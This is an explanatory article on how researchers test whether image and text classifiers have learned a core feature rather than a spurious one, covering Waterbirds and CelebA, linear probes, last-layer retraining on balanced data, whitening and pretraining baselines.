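# How to tell whether a neural network has learned a core feature: probes, sample counts and information measures

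## What it means for a network to have learned a feature

A neural network classifier can learn any property of its training examples that helps predict their labels. A core feature is a property that determines the label. A spurious feature is correlated with the label in the training data but does not determine it, so a network that relies on it makes mistakes when the two do not occur together. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training Is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, cite the case of networks that were meant to recognise pneumonia in chest X-rays but relied on metal tokens that particular hospitals place in the picture. To repair such a network, one needs to know whether it also learned what pneumonia looks like. Researchers have several tests for this, but they can disagree, partly because "learned" has more than one meaning.

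### Waterbirds and its four groups

Much of the research uses one artificial dataset, Waterbirds. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, made it by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto water backgrounds (ocean or lake) or land backgrounds (bamboo or broadleaf forest). Seabirds and waterfowl, such as albatrosses, pelicans and mallards, count as waterbirds, and every other species counts as a landbird. The classifier has to tell waterbirds from landbirds, so the bird is the core feature. The background is a spurious feature because 95% of the waterbirds in the training set appear on water and 95% of the landbirds appear on land.

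A group consists of the examples that share one combination of label and spurious feature. Waterbirds has four, with these numbers of training images:

| | Land background | Water background |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird | 3,498 | 184 |
| Waterbird | 56 | 1,057 |

*Just Train Twice* (2021) calls the two groups in which bird and background disagree the minority groups and the other two the majority groups.

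Papers disagree on which count belongs to which group. Kirichenko and colleagues assign 3,498 images to waterbirds on water, 184 to waterbirds on land, 56 to landbirds on water and 1,057 to landbirds on land, and *A Differentiable Rank-Based Objective For Better Feature Learning* (2025) repeats this. That assignment is wrong, because the dataset's own paper, by Sagawa and colleagues, identifies the smallest group, with 56 images, as waterbirds on land. If those are 5% of the waterbirds, there are about 1,120 waterbirds and 3,675 landbirds, and 5% of the landbirds is about 184. The counts in *ExMap* (2024) agree with this. Both assignments add up to 4,795 images and fit the 95% split, so those checks don't reveal the error. The swap doesn't affect published worst-group scores, since the lowest of four accuracies is the same whatever the groups are called. It does misrepresent the training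 data, in which more than three quarters of the birds are landbirds and 56 images, not 184, show waterbirds on land.

Sagawa and colleagues trained a ResNet-50, an image network with 50 layers, on these pictures in the ordinary way, by minimising the average loss. It classified every training image correctly. On new images its average accuracy was 97.3%, but its worst-group accuracy, the lowest test accuracy over all groups, was 60.0%. The average barely reflects this failure because it weights each group by its share of the training data. Waterbirds on land make up 1.2% of that data, so 60% accuracy on them lowers the average by less than half a percentage point. When the researchers stopped training after one pass through the data, the worst-group accuracy was 6.7% and the average was still 93.8%.

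Such a score shows that the network makes mistakes when bird and background disagree, but not why. The network may have no bird detector, meaning that nothing in its activations distinguishes a gull from a sparrow, or it may have a good one and follow the background anyway. If it has a detector, a developer can keep the network and refit only its last layer, on examples in which the background no longer predicts the bird. Refitting won't work without a bird detector, so the developer then has to train the network again with other data or another objective. Sagawa and colleagues changed the objective. Their method, group DRO, minimises the loss of whichever group is doing worst. It needs a group label for every training image, and with early stopping it brought the worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds to 86.0%.

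A developer who wrongly believes that the detector is missing retrains the whole network when refitting the last layer might have been enough. One who wrongly believes that it is present refits the last layer and still has a classifier that relies on the background. Much work before 2022 blamed failures of this kind on the features that networks learn, whereas Kirichenko and colleagues argued that the features are mostly adequate and that the last layer weights them badly.

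CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, poses the same problem, with hair colour (blond or dark) as the label and gender as the spurious feature. Only 1,387 of its 162,770 training images show blond men. With ordinary training, Sagawa and colleagues got an average accuracy of 94.8% but a worst-group accuracy of 41.1%.

### Representations and probes

A classifier of this sort has two parts. The feature extractor, which is nearly the whole network, turns an input $x$ into a vector of activations $h$, the representation. In a ResNet-50 this vector has 2,048 entries. The last layer, whose only input is $h$, computes one score, or logit, for each class as a weighted sum of those entries, $z = Wh + b$, and the class with the highest logit is the prediction.

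To find out what the representation offers, researchers train a probe on it. A probe is a separate classifier that receives $h$ and predicts a chosen property, while the network's own weights stay frozen. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, gave the method its usual form. Their probe for layer $k$ is

$$f_k(h_k) = \mathrm{softmax}(W_k h_k + b_k),$$

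where the softmax function turns scores into probabilities, and training chooses $W_k$ and $b_k$ so as to minimise the cross-entropy loss on labelled examples. No gradient flows from the probe back into the network, so the measurement leaves the network as it was; Alain and Bengio compare probes to thermometers. Fitting a linear probe is also a convex problem. It has no local minima in which a poor fit could get stuck, and a bad score therefore reflects the representation, the probe's linear form or a shortage of data, rather than bad luck in the search. Alain and Bengio mostly predicted the classes for which the network had trained, but they pointed out that the same procedure works for any other labels.

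The choice of training examples matters a great deal when probing for a core feature. On the Waterbirds training set, a probe that reads only the background is right 95% of the time, so its score will look like evidence of a bird detector. In balanced data, every group has the same number of examples, so the background does not predict the bird and the same probe scores 50%. In the official validation and test sets, each kind of bird appears equally often on land and on water, but landbirds outnumber waterbirds, so the groups are not all the same size. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore kept all the images of the smallest group and drew an equal number at random from each of the others.

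### Three senses of "learned"

The weakest sense is that the information survives in the activations. Information theory makes this exact. Write $C$ for the core feature, $X$ for the image and $H$ for the representation. Because the network computes $H$ from $X$ alone, the data processing inequality gives

$$I(C;H) \le I(C;X),$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the number of bits that one variable reveals about another. Layers can lose information about the bird and can never add any. If a layer has discarded it, no later layer and no probe can bring it back, so a network that fails this condition has certainly not learned the feature.

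Passing this test shows very little about what a network has learned. If a network's layers are invertible, the image can be reconstructed exactly from $H$. Then $H$ determines $X$, and $X$ determines $C$, so no uncertainty about $C$ remains given $H$. The same argument applies when $C$ is the background, the brightness of the top left pixel, or any other property of the input. It also applies to an untrained network with random weights, provided that its layers are invertible, and to the image file itself. By this standard, even the network that fails on waterbirds on land would count as having learned birds if its layers were invertible.

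A more useful sense is that the feature can be extracted easily. Alain and Bengio illustrate the difference with a photograph of a lion and a hex dump of the image file. The dump holds at least as much information, but only the photograph helps a person decide whether to run. They measured ease of extraction in a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, by fitting a linear probe at successive depths. The probe's error in naming the object fell from 94% after the first residual block to 31% after the last, although the information about the object cannot have increased between them.

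Part of that improvement may come from the deeper probes having larger inputs. Alain and Bengio kept the probes small by pooling each channel over the whole image, which left one number per channel, and later layers have more channels (2,048 against 256). But the error also fell from 77% to 51% across the six blocks with 1,024 channels, and a difference in input size cannot explain that drop.

How easily a property can be extracted always depends on the probe and the standard of comparison. A powerful enough probe may compute the property itself from simpler information in the representation. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), describes such a property as computable from the representation but not encoded in it in any meaningful way. Even a linear probe can make a network seem to have learned more than it has. On MNIST,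 a set of handwritten digits, Alain and Bengio found that the layers of an untrained network cut the probe's test error from 8% to 2%. High accuracy alone does not show that training produced the feature.

In the strongest sense, a network has learned a feature when its output depends on that feature. A representation may also hold what Barez and colleagues describe as leftover information from earlier processing, which no later computation uses. A probe can detect this information as easily as any other, so the survey lists "the model uses this property" among the claims that probing cannot support. Showing that the model uses a feature requires altering the feature and recording what happens to the prediction. It is safer to infer that a probe can find a feature the output depends on. The last layer is linear, so if changing the bird shifts a logit on average, it also shifts the representation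 along a direction that a linear probe can find.

### Criteria and verdicts

Four criteria turn ease of extraction into something measurable.

- Linear decodability is the accuracy with which a linear probe predicts the feature on held-out examples.
- Nonlinear probing replaces the linear classifier with a small neural network, which can also read a feature that no single linear boundary separates.
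- Sample complexity is the number of labelled examples that a probe needs to reach a stated loss or accuracy.
- Measures from information theory give the answer in bits, either as usable information (how much a stated family of probes can reduce uncertainty about the label) or as description length (how many bits it takes to transmit the labels to someone who holds the representations, including the cost of learning the probe).

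Combined with evidence about the output, these criteria lead to one of four verdicts, which a deliberately crude model of the last layer helps to keep apart. Let $c$ be $+1$ for a waterbird and $-1$ for a landbird, let $s$ be $+1$ for water and $-1$ for land, and let the logit for "waterbird" be

$$z = w_c c + w_s s,$$

with both weights zero or positive. The network answers "waterbird" when $z$ is above zero. The additive form has some support. Kirichenko and colleagues ran a Waterbirds network on each bird alone and each background alone, and the sum of the two logits came close to the logit for the combined picture.

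The core feature is used when $w_c$ exceeds $w_s$, so that the bird determines the prediction even when the background points to the other class. It is outweighed when $w_c$ is above zero but smaller than $w_s$, so that the bird affects every prediction but the background determines the answer when the two conflict. It is represented but unused when a probe can read $c$ from the representation but $w_c$ is zero. It is missing when the representation contains no more information about $c$ than a suitable control, such as the representation of an untrained network with the same architecture.

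In this model, an outweighed, an unused and a missing feature all make the network misclassify every bird on the wrong background, so worst-group accuracy cannot distinguish them. Removing the background ($s = 0$) identifies an outweighed feature, because the network then answers correctly, whereas with an unused or missing feature it guesses. Kirichenko and colleagues tried this with a network whose training set contained no minority examples. Its worst-group accuracy was 38.4% on ordinary test images and 94% on the same birds against plain grey, close to the 95.5% of a network trained only on birds against grey. The network therefore had a bird detector, but the background had outweighed it. Because the network started from weights trained on ImageNet, the result doesn't show how much of the detector came from Waterbirds.

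Blanking out the spurious feature can also affect the network's prediction. In another experiment by the same researchers, the spurious feature was a handwritten 0 or 1 in the top half of the image. They warned that a network may treat an empty half as a 1, because a 1 has fewer white pixels than a 0. The network could then fail the test even if it detects the core feature reliably.

"Missing" is the most serious diagnosis because, unlike "outweighed" or "unused", it leaves the developer nothing to refit. It is also the hardest to justify, because it rests on a probe's failure. Barez and colleagues note that low accuracy can mean either that the information is absent or that the probe is not expressive enough to read it. They list concluding "not encoded" from low accuracy alone among the improper uses of probing.

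## Retraining the last layer on balanced data

The standard linear test for a core feature replaces the network's last layer with a new one trained on balanced data, keeping the earlier layers frozen. If the new classifier recognises waterbirds on land, the frozen representation must contain information about the bird that a linear classifier can use. Kirichenko and colleagues called this method deep feature reweighting (DFR) and proposed it for repairing existing classifiers as well as examining them.

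### The procedure

Kirichenko and colleagues first trained each network in the ordinary way, on the full unbalanced training set without group labels. They used a ResNet-50 for images and BERT, a language model, for text, both with pretrained starting weights. The test then has six steps.

1. Run held-out examples through the frozen network and save each representation $h$. Kirichenko and colleagues used the validation set.
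2. Draw a balanced subset at random, with every group cut down to the size of the smallest.
3. Standardise the activations: for each entry of $h$, subtract its mean over the balanced data and divide by its standard deviation.
4. Fit a logistic regression with an $\ell_1$ penalty to the standardised vectors.
5. Repeat the draw and the fit ten times, and average the ten sets of weights.
6. Measure the averaged classifier's accuracy on each group of the test set and report the lowest.

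For a problem with two classes, coded as $y_i = +1$ and $y_i = -1$, step 4 chooses the weights $w$ and the intercept $b$ that minimise

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\left(1+e^{-y_i(w^\top \tilde h_i+b)}\right)+\frac{1}{C}\,\lVert w\rVert_1 ,$$

where $\tilde h_i$ is the standardised representation of example $i$, $n$ is the number of balanced examples and $\lVert w\rVert_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of the weights. The first term is the usual cross-entropy loss. The second makes every weight costly and sets many of them to exactly zero, so the classifier can drop activations that don't help. Waterbirds yields only about 500 balanced images for 2,048 activations. With so few examples a classifier can fit the labels through coincidences, and Kirichenko and colleagues got lower scores without the penalty.

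A smaller constant $C$ means a stronger penalty. Kirichenko and colleagues tried seven values between 1 and 0.01. They fitted the classifier on half of the validation set, kept the value that gave the best worst-group accuracy on the other half, and then refitted on the whole validation set. Because the loss is a sum over examples, the penalty for a given $C$ has less effect as the balanced set grows, so researchers who compare sets of different sizes need to tune $C$ for each.

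### Four benchmarks before and after

Kirichenko and colleagues applied the procedure to Waterbirds, CelebA and two text datasets, MultiNLI and CivilComments. In MultiNLI the network classifies whether one sentence contradicts another, follows from it or does neither. The spurious feature is the presence of negation words such as "never", which are correlated with contradiction. In CivilComments the network classifies whether an online comment is toxic, and the spurious feature is whether the comment mentions a group defined by, for example, gender, race or religion.

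| | Worst group, original | Worst group, retrained | Average, original | Average, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 92.9% | 98.1% | 94.2% |
| CelebA | 46.9% | 88.3% | 95.3% | 91.3% |
| MultiNLI | 65.9% | 74.7% | 82.8% | 82.1% |
| CivilComments | 55.6% | 70.1% | 92.1% | 87.2% |

These are means over five runs. The average accuracy falls because the new classifier relies less on a spurious feature that predicts the correct label for most training examples. The retrained networks came close to the worst-group accuracy of group DRO, which Kirichenko and colleagues list as 91.4% on Waterbirds, 88.9% on CelebA, 77.7% on MultiNLI and 69.9% on CivilComments. Unlike group DRO, retraining needs group labels only for the validation set.

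The retrained score also depends much less on how the network was originally trained. Kirichenko and colleagues trained Waterbirds networks under eight combinations of learning rate, weight decay, batch size and data augmentation. The original worst-group accuracy ranged from 24.1% to 76.5%, but after retraining the last layer the range was 88.0% to 93.1%. The network that had scored 24.1% reached 88.0%. Most of the difference between the networks lay in the last layer, so their original predictions exaggerated how much they differed in what they had learned about birds.

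### What the score measures

The new classifier has the same form as the layer it replaces and reads the same vector. Standardising doesn't change this, because the rescaling can be moved into the weights. If $\mu_j$ and $\sigma_j$ are the mean and standard deviation of activation $j$, then

$$w^\top \tilde h + b = \sum_j \frac{w_j}{\sigma_j}\,h_j + \Big(b-\sum_j \frac{w_j\mu_j}{\sigma_j}\Big),$$

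which is again a weighted sum of the original activations plus a constant. The average of ten linear classifiers is linear too. The outcome is an ordinary network of the original architecture with different numbers in its last layer, and its score shows how well the existing network could perform if nothing else changed.

A high score is stronger evidence than a low one, because the best possible last layer does at least as well as the one the procedure found, apart from chance variation in the test set. A score of 93% shows that a linear classifier can read the bird from the representation, but a score of 60% may only mean that the procedure missed a better classifier. The score also doesn't measure how much weight the original last layer gave to the bird, because the procedure discards those weights. A feature can score 93% whether the network never used it or used it but gave other features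 more weight.

To test whether the classifier learns what a waterbird looks like from the balanced examples themselves, Kirichenko and colleagues trained all the layers from scratch on the balanced validation data. Worst-group accuracy was 35.6% on Waterbirds and 77.8% on CelebA, compared with 93.1% and 88.3% when they refitted only the last layer. The balanced data alone is clearly too small to learn the task from on Waterbirds, so most of the information has to come from the frozen layers. Refitting the last block of layers as well lowered the scores to 90.7% and 83.0%.

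Retraining only the last layer can also achieve much less than retraining the whole network. Kirichenko and colleagues tested networks on pictures whose shape belongs to one class and whose texture belongs to another. A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet followed the shape in 21.4% of its decisions. When they refitted its last layer on a version of ImageNet in which an image-editing method had removed the original textures, the share rose to 34.0%. A ResNet-50 trained on those altered images from the start reached 81.4%. The original network evidently represented some shape information that its last layer underweighted.

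### The need for a ceiling

A worst-group accuracy of 75% could mean that the representation lacks half of what the classifier needs, or that the task is hard and this architecture can't do much better. To tell which, researchers compare the score with a ceiling, the accuracy of the same architecture trained on data without the spurious correlation.

For Waterbirds the ceiling is easy to obtain because the pictures are composites. Kirichenko and colleagues changed the backgrounds so that land and water were equally common behind each kind of bird, and a ResNet-50 trained on this set had a worst-group accuracy of 91.9%. The retrained classifier, whose frozen layers came from training with the 95% correlation, scored 92.9%. By this standard its representation of birds is as good as one learned without a shortcut. It can score above the ceiling because the ceiling comes from a particular network,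 trained for 50 epochs instead of 100 and with a different weight decay, so a difference of one point either way means little.

The ceiling also divides a network's failure into two parts:

$$A_{\text{ceiling}}-A_{\text{original}}=(A_{\text{retrained}}-A_{\text{original}})+(A_{\text{ceiling}}-A_{\text{retrained}}).$$

The first bracket is the accuracy that retraining the last layer recovers. The second is the loss that remains, which may come from the representation or from a badly fitted probe. In the hardest version of a dataset of coloured digits, for instance, retraining raised worst-group accuracy from 0% to 77.3%, still 17.2 points below the ceiling of 94.5%.

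Natural data rarely allows such a clean comparison, since gender in CelebA portraits is harder to reassign than the background in Waterbirds. Researchers use substitutes instead. One is to train a whole network on a subset of the training data with equal groups. Kirichenko and colleagues list this baseline at 85.6% on CelebA and 68.9% on MultiNLI, both below the retrained scores. But equal groups leave only about 3% of CelebA's training portraits, so the baseline reflects what a network can learn from very little data and is too low to serve as a ceiling. Group DRO is a better reference because it uses all the data. The retrained network is within a point of it on CelebA and three points behind on MultiNLI. The gap on MultiNLI could come from group DRO learning a better representation or a better last layer, and accuracy alone can't show which.

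### A yardstick for representations

*On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues, 2022) uses last-layer retraining to separate those two explanations. The researchers trained networks in different ways, then applied the same retraining procedure to all of them and compared the scores. Since every last layer is then fitted on the same kind of balanced data, the remaining differences should reflect the representations.

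On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 68.8% with ordinary training and 90.6% with group DRO and early stopping. After retraining, the figures were 91.1% for ordinary training and 90.0% for group DRO. Izmailov and colleagues repeated the comparison on CelebA, MultiNLI, CivilComments, satellite images and chest X-rays, and added methods that give more weight to rare classes or rare groups. After retraining, no method beat ordinary training by more than one or two points on any dataset. Retraining did not improve the best group DRO networks, except on the satellite images, where the validation and test pictures were more recent than the training pictures. The researchers concluded that group DRO's advantage comes mainly from a better last layer.

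Worst-group accuracy can rank networks differently before and after the last layer is retrained. On CelebA, the network trained without weight decay (a penalty on large weights throughout the network) had the lowest worst-group accuracy before retraining, about five points behind the best setting, and the highest after it. Weight decay had helped the last layer rely less on gender but had not improved the representation of hair colour. Similarly, early stopping often greatly raised the accuracy measured before retraining but made little difference to the accuracy measured after it. Late in training, the last layer may come to rely more on the spurious feature while the core feature can still be read from the representation.

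Architecture and pretraining mattered more. Izmailov and colleagues compared 78 models on each of Waterbirds and CelebA and 40 on each of the satellite and X-ray datasets. Except on the X-rays, worst-group accuracy after retraining rose roughly linearly with the original network's average accuracy. The best model, ConvNeXt Large, a convolutional network pretrained on a much larger version of ImageNet, reached 97.2% on Waterbirds. A ceiling therefore applies only to one architecture and one kind of pretraining, and a ResNet-50's 92.9% is below what another network can reach.

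Izmailov and colleagues also fitted the new last layer to predict the spurious feature instead of the label. For a ResNet-50 trained on Waterbirds without data augmentation, the worst-group accuracy for the background was 91.4%, about as high as for the bird. Retraining the last layer to predict the label leaves the background information in the network but gives it less weight. The researchers suggested that blanking out random blocks of the training images leads a network to represent the background even better, because a block is more likely to cover a whole bird than a whole landscape. Their evidence was a score of 91.8% with this augmentation against 91.4% without it. The scores without augmentation varied by half a point between runs, so this difference is too small to support the claim.

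### How the choice of probe changes the score

All these comparisons keep the probing procedure fixed. Changing it can alter the score by as much as changing the network.

The source of the balanced data makes a large difference. When Kirichenko and colleagues drew it from the original training set instead of the validation set, worst-group accuracy after retraining fell from 88.3% to 80.7% on CelebA, from 92.9% to 90.2% on Waterbirds, from 74.7% to 71.5% on MultiNLI and from 70.1% to 58.0% on CivilComments. A shortage of examples can't explain the drop on CelebA, because the training set provided more than seven times as many balanced portraits as the validation set, which contains only 182 blond men. Kirichenko and colleagues' explanation is that the network has already fitted the minority examples in its training set and represents them differently from new examples of the same groups.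 They saw this shift in a plot of the Waterbirds representations, and when they left the minority groups out of initial training and used them only for retraining, worst-group accuracy on CelebA recovered to 89.0%. A probe fitted on examples that the network has already seen can thus underrate the core feature.

Each balanced draw from CelebA's validation set uses only 728 of its 19,867 portraits, so averaging refits over several draws lets the classifier learn from more of them. A single refit reached 85%, and the average of three reached 88.6%. Further refits added little.

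Kirichenko and colleagues also stress that the groups should be balanced by discarding examples, not by drawing from the small groups more often. When they refitted the last layer on validation data with repeated draws, they got 89.2% on Waterbirds but 67.7% on CelebA. Those runs also used a different optimiser and a fixed number of passes through the data, so the 20-point gap on CelebA isn't due to the sampling alone.

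A newer result concerns the standardising step. Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026), in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, analysed probes with an $\ell_2$ penalty, which is proportional to the sum of the squared weights. Let $\lambda_k$ be the variance of the representation along its $k$-th principal direction, and let $v_k$ be the probe's weight on that direction once it has been rescaled to unit variance. Then

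$$\lVert w\rVert_2^2=\sum_k \frac{v_k^2}{\lambda_k}.$$

Along a direction with a large variance, a probe needs a smaller weight to have the same influence on the prediction, so the penalty is smaller. If the background varies a lot in the representation and the bird only a little, the penalty biases the probe towards the background, even when the bird separates the classes just as well.

Whitening removes this tendency by rescaling every principal direction to unit variance, whereas standardising rescales only the individual activations. For example, if a hundred activations all track the background and are perfectly correlated with one another, each has a variance of one after standardising, but the direction they share has a variance of 100.

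Holstege and colleagues fitted such probes on the unbalanced training data, with weights that made the two classes count equally. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 13.5 percentage points higher with whitening than with no preprocessing, and 23.6 points higher than with standardising. Whitening is a linear change of coordinates, so it doesn't enlarge the set of classifiers that a last layer can express. The network and the examples were also the same in all three cases, so the differences came entirely from which classifier the fitting procedure selected.

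Whitening helps less when the data is already balanced. Holstege and colleagues added it to last-layer retraining and found a gain on Waterbirds but no significant difference on CelebA or MultiNLI. Their Waterbirds validation split had only 13 images in its smallest group, so a balanced subset could hold at most 52, about a tenth of what Kirichenko and colleagues used. The gain may therefore be more relevant to probes trained on very little data than to the standard procedure. Whitening also helps only if the spurious feature is the one with the large variance, and Holstege and colleagues suggest that this may not be true of negation words in MultiNLI. Whitening takes little compute, so someone checking whether a feature is present can try it after a low score.

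### Why retraining works

Some of the early enthusiasm for retraining came from a surprising report that refitting the last layer improved worst-group accuracy even when the held-out data was as unbalanced as the training set. If that were so, refitting could raise the score without removing the spurious correlation, and it would be harder to tell what the refit had revealed. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) tested two explanations for the improvement in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*.

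They first considered an explanation that combines two known effects. In neural collapse, which can occur late in training, the representations of all the training examples in a class converge on the class average. The majority groups dominate that average, so the last layer would be biased towards them. The representations of held-out examples don't collapse this way, and gradient descent on them tends towards the maximum-margin classifier, the one that leaves the widest gap between the classes. Under some conditions, that classifier also has the best worst-group accuracy.

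The experiments contradicted both halves of this account. To measure collapse, Hill and colleagues used

$$\mathcal{NC}_1=\frac{1}{K}\,\mathrm{tr}\big(\Sigma_A\Sigma_R^{\dagger}\big),$$

where $K$ is the number of classes, $\Sigma_A$ is the covariance of the representations around their class averages, $\Sigma_R$ is the covariance of the class averages themselves and $\dagger$ marks the pseudo-inverse. The quantity goes to zero under collapse. On all four benchmarks it stayed well away from zero, even after more than three times the usual amount of training, and its values on training and held-out data were within a factor of ten of each other. The maximum-margin half did no better. After ten times the usual number of steps, the refitted last layer had still not converged to the maximum-margin classifier. The smallest margin in a group also predicted that group's test accuracy poorly, with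 correlations between −0.14 and 0.53.

The alternative explanation was that refitting helped because the held-out data was better balanced. Hill and colleagues varied the ratio of minority to majority examples from 0.05 to 1, separately for the training set and the held-out set, while keeping the amount of data constant. They compared a network with a refitted last layer against a network trained on all the data, including the held-out set. Refitting gave a clear improvement only when the held-out set was better balanced than the training set, and it reduced performance when the held-out set was less balanced. On the unmodified benchmarks, refitting without any balancing did not beat ordinary training. The earlier gains came from steps that balanced the data indirectly, such as giving equal weight to each class or extra weight to the examples that the network got wrong.

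A network refitted at a given ratio performed much like one trained from the start at that ratio. Across ratios, the two scores correlated at 0.99 or higher on CivilComments and about 0.9 or higher on Waterbirds. The match was looser on MultiNLI (0.74 to 0.87) and erratic on CelebA, where one correlation was only 0.35. On MultiNLI, worst-group accuracy fell as the groups approached equal size, because the best mix contains more majority examples. Refitting on equal groups, the conventional choice, can therefore understate the accuracy a representation supports.

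These results support the view that the features were already in the representation. Hill and colleagues found no sign that refitting works through some special property of held-out data or gradient descent, which might otherwise explain a high score. Balancing the data for the last layer alone worked roughly as well as balancing it for the whole network, as one would expect if unbalanced training leaves the core feature largely intact. Their findings also mean that a probe fitted on unbalanced held-out data is a poor test, because it can inherit the network's bias and miss a feature that a balanced probe would find.

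The study does not explain how the networks learned these features. Hill and colleagues say that retraining relies on the key assumption that ordinary training learns both core and spurious features, and that this assumption still lacks a substantial theoretical justification. They also leave open how refitting on balanced data shifts weight from spurious features to core ones. Their networks started from pretrained weights, as did those of Kirichenko and colleagues on these benchmarks. Izmailov and colleagues got 88.2% on Waterbirds by refitting only the last layer of an ImageNet network whose earlier layers had never been trained on Waterbirds.

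## Checking that training created the feature and that the probe reads it

ImageNet weights alone can support a high score on Waterbirds, so a high score after retraining doesn't show that the network learned anything about birds from that dataset. A developer who only wants a working classifier can ignore where the ability came from, but it matters for the broader claim that networks learn the core feature from ordinary training on biased data.

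A high score can also mislead if the probe reads a property that correlates with the kind of bird even in balanced data, such as size, while the representation holds little about the kind of bird itself.

### Scores before training

Kirichenko and colleagues refitted the last layer of ResNet-50s with different histories. The table gives the worst-group accuracy after refitting.

| How the frozen layers got their weights | Waterbirds | CelebA |
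|---|---|---|
| ImageNet only | 88.7% | 73.1% |
| ImageNet, then ordinary training on the dataset | 92.9% | 88.3% |
| ImageNet, then training on the dataset without its minority groups | 89.9% | 89.0% |
| Random weights, then ordinary training on the dataset | 53.9% | 85.0% |

On Waterbirds, most of the bird detector came from ImageNet pretraining. Training on Waterbirds raised the score only from 88.7% to 92.9%. A network that started from random weights reached 53.9%, little better than guessing between two classes. Kirichenko and colleagues attribute this low score to the small training set, since 4,795 images are too few to learn good visual features from scratch.

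The results differ on CelebA, where ImageNet weights alone supported 73.1% and training on the portraits added 15.2 points. With 162,770 portraits to learn from, even a network that started from random weights reached 85.0%, although its original last layer had scored 39.8%. This network had seen no other data, so training on CelebA must have produced nearly everything it represents about hair colour beyond what an untrained network of the same architecture would represent.

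Results from networks trained without minority groups need the most careful interpretation. Kirichenko and colleagues removed every waterbird on land and every landbird on water from the Waterbirds training set, so the background predicted the label perfectly. They also removed the blond men from CelebA. Refitting raised worst-group accuracy from 31.9% to 89.9% on Waterbirds and from 21.7% to 89.0% on CelebA. They concluded that ordinary training extracts the core features well enough even when a network has seen no minority examples.

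The CelebA result is stronger evidence that training created the feature than the Waterbirds result is. The CelebA score is 15.9 points above what ImageNet weights alone support, while the Waterbirds score is only 1.2 points above. The Waterbirds experiment mainly shows that training did not destroy a feature the network already had. That is still informative, because the network could have met its training objective using the background alone and let the bird detector decay. But it is weak evidence that a network learns to recognise birds from data in which the background predicts the label.

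These comparisons also differ in the data used for refitting. Kirichenko and colleagues refitted the networks trained without minority groups on balanced images from the training set, and the ImageNet-only network on balanced images from the validation set. Waterbirds provided about 224 such training images and 532 validation images, which may have lowered the no-minority score. CelebA provided about 5,500 and 728, which may have raised it. The gain from ordinary training on CelebA avoids this problem because both of its scores come from refits on validation data, and at 15.2 points it is nearly as large.

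### Why the gain is the evidence

To say that training on a dataset created a feature is to say that the probe would have done worse if the network had skipped that training. The baseline estimates how the probe would have done in that case, so the relevant quantity is

$$\Delta = A_{\text{trained}} - A_{\text{start}},$$

where $A_{\text{trained}}$ is the probe's accuracy on the trained network and $A_{\text{start}}$ is its accuracy on the same network with its starting weights. The absolute score can't replace $\Delta$. Izmailov and colleagues found that ConvNeXt XLarge, a large network pretrained on an ImageNet version with about 22,000 classes, reached 88.3% on CelebA before it had trained on a single portrait. That is exactly what Kirichenko and colleagues' ResNet-50 reached after training on all of them.

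A difference in points understates improvements near the top of the scale, so it also helps to look at the share of the initial errors that training removed, $\Delta/(100-A_{\text{start}})$. Ordinary training removed 37% of the worst group's errors on Waterbirds and 57% on CelebA. Without the minority groups, the shares were 11% and 59%.

Izmailov and colleagues measured both scores for many architectures. Training on Waterbirds made little difference for most of them. ConvNeXt Large, pretrained on the same larger ImageNet, scored 94% before and 94.3% after. They point out that many of the Waterbirds species are classes in that version of ImageNet. (Elsewhere they report 97.2% for a version of ConvNeXt Large trained further on standard ImageNet, which may explain the difference.) They warn against using Waterbirds as the main measure of feature learning, especially for networks with large-scale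 pretraining.

The warning also applies to negative conclusions. The ceiling for a ResNet-50 on Waterbirds is 91.9%, and ImageNet weights alone already give 88.7%, so even training without any shortcut could have added only about three points on this test. A small gain on Waterbirds therefore can't show that the shortcut prevented learning.

On three other datasets, CelebA, the satellite images and the chest X-rays, training improved the score after refitting for every model that Izmailov and colleagues tried. The satellite images and X-rays look very different from ImageNet photographs, so a network can't simply reuse the features it learned there. Pretraining still helped on the satellite images, where a ResNet-50 that started from random weights was not competitive.

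Training can also make a feature harder to read. In many of the models, the gender of the person in a CelebA portrait became less linearly decodable as the network trained on hair colour. $\Delta$ is then negative, and a researcher who looked only at the final score might conclude that training had created a feature that it had partly erased.

On CelebA, the share of a feature credited to ImageNet pretraining or to training on the portraits depends on which came first, because each can supply much of what the other supplies. A network trained on the portraits reaches 85.0% from random weights and 88.3% from pretrained weights, so pretraining adds 3.3 points. Training on the portraits adds 15.2 points to a network already trained on ImageNet. The gain over the starting weights shows only whether this training run improved this network.

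The baseline also depends on the kind of probe. When Kirichenko and colleagues took the ImageNet weights and tuned the whole network on balanced CelebA validation data, without the CelebA training set, worst-group accuracy was 84.4%, against 73.1% for a linear classifier on the frozen layers. This tuning may have added new information to the network, or ImageNet training may already have produced much of the relevant information in a form that a linear classifier could not use. The same experiment on Waterbirds gave 89.3%, almost the same as the linear result.

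The comparison is incomplete for the text datasets because they have no counterpart to Kirichenko and colleagues' ImageNet baselines. In CivilComments, removing the minority groups left only toxic comments that mention a protected group and harmless ones that don't. Worst-group accuracy fell to 8.4%, and refitting raised it to 66.5%. But the network started from BERT, which had already been trained on books and Wikipedia, so without a baseline we can't tell how much it learned about toxicity from the comments.

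### Correlations that balancing leaves in place

If a probe scores higher on the trained network than on the starting weights, training improved something the probe can read, which may not be the core feature. Balanced data rule out only the cues that a researcher has listed. Suppose that in a Waterbirds-like dataset, on both land and water backgrounds, 85% of the waterbirds are larger than a certain size and 85% of the landbirds are smaller. A probe that reads only size then has an accuracy of 85% in all four groups, and therefore in the worst group, even if the backgrounds are balanced.

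One could balance size as well, but balancing more cues soon uses up the data. With a two-valued label and $k$ two-valued cues there are $2^{k+1}$ groups. Five cues make 64 groups, so the 1,199 images in the Waterbirds validation set would average fewer than 19 per group, and balancing would limit every group to the size of the smallest.

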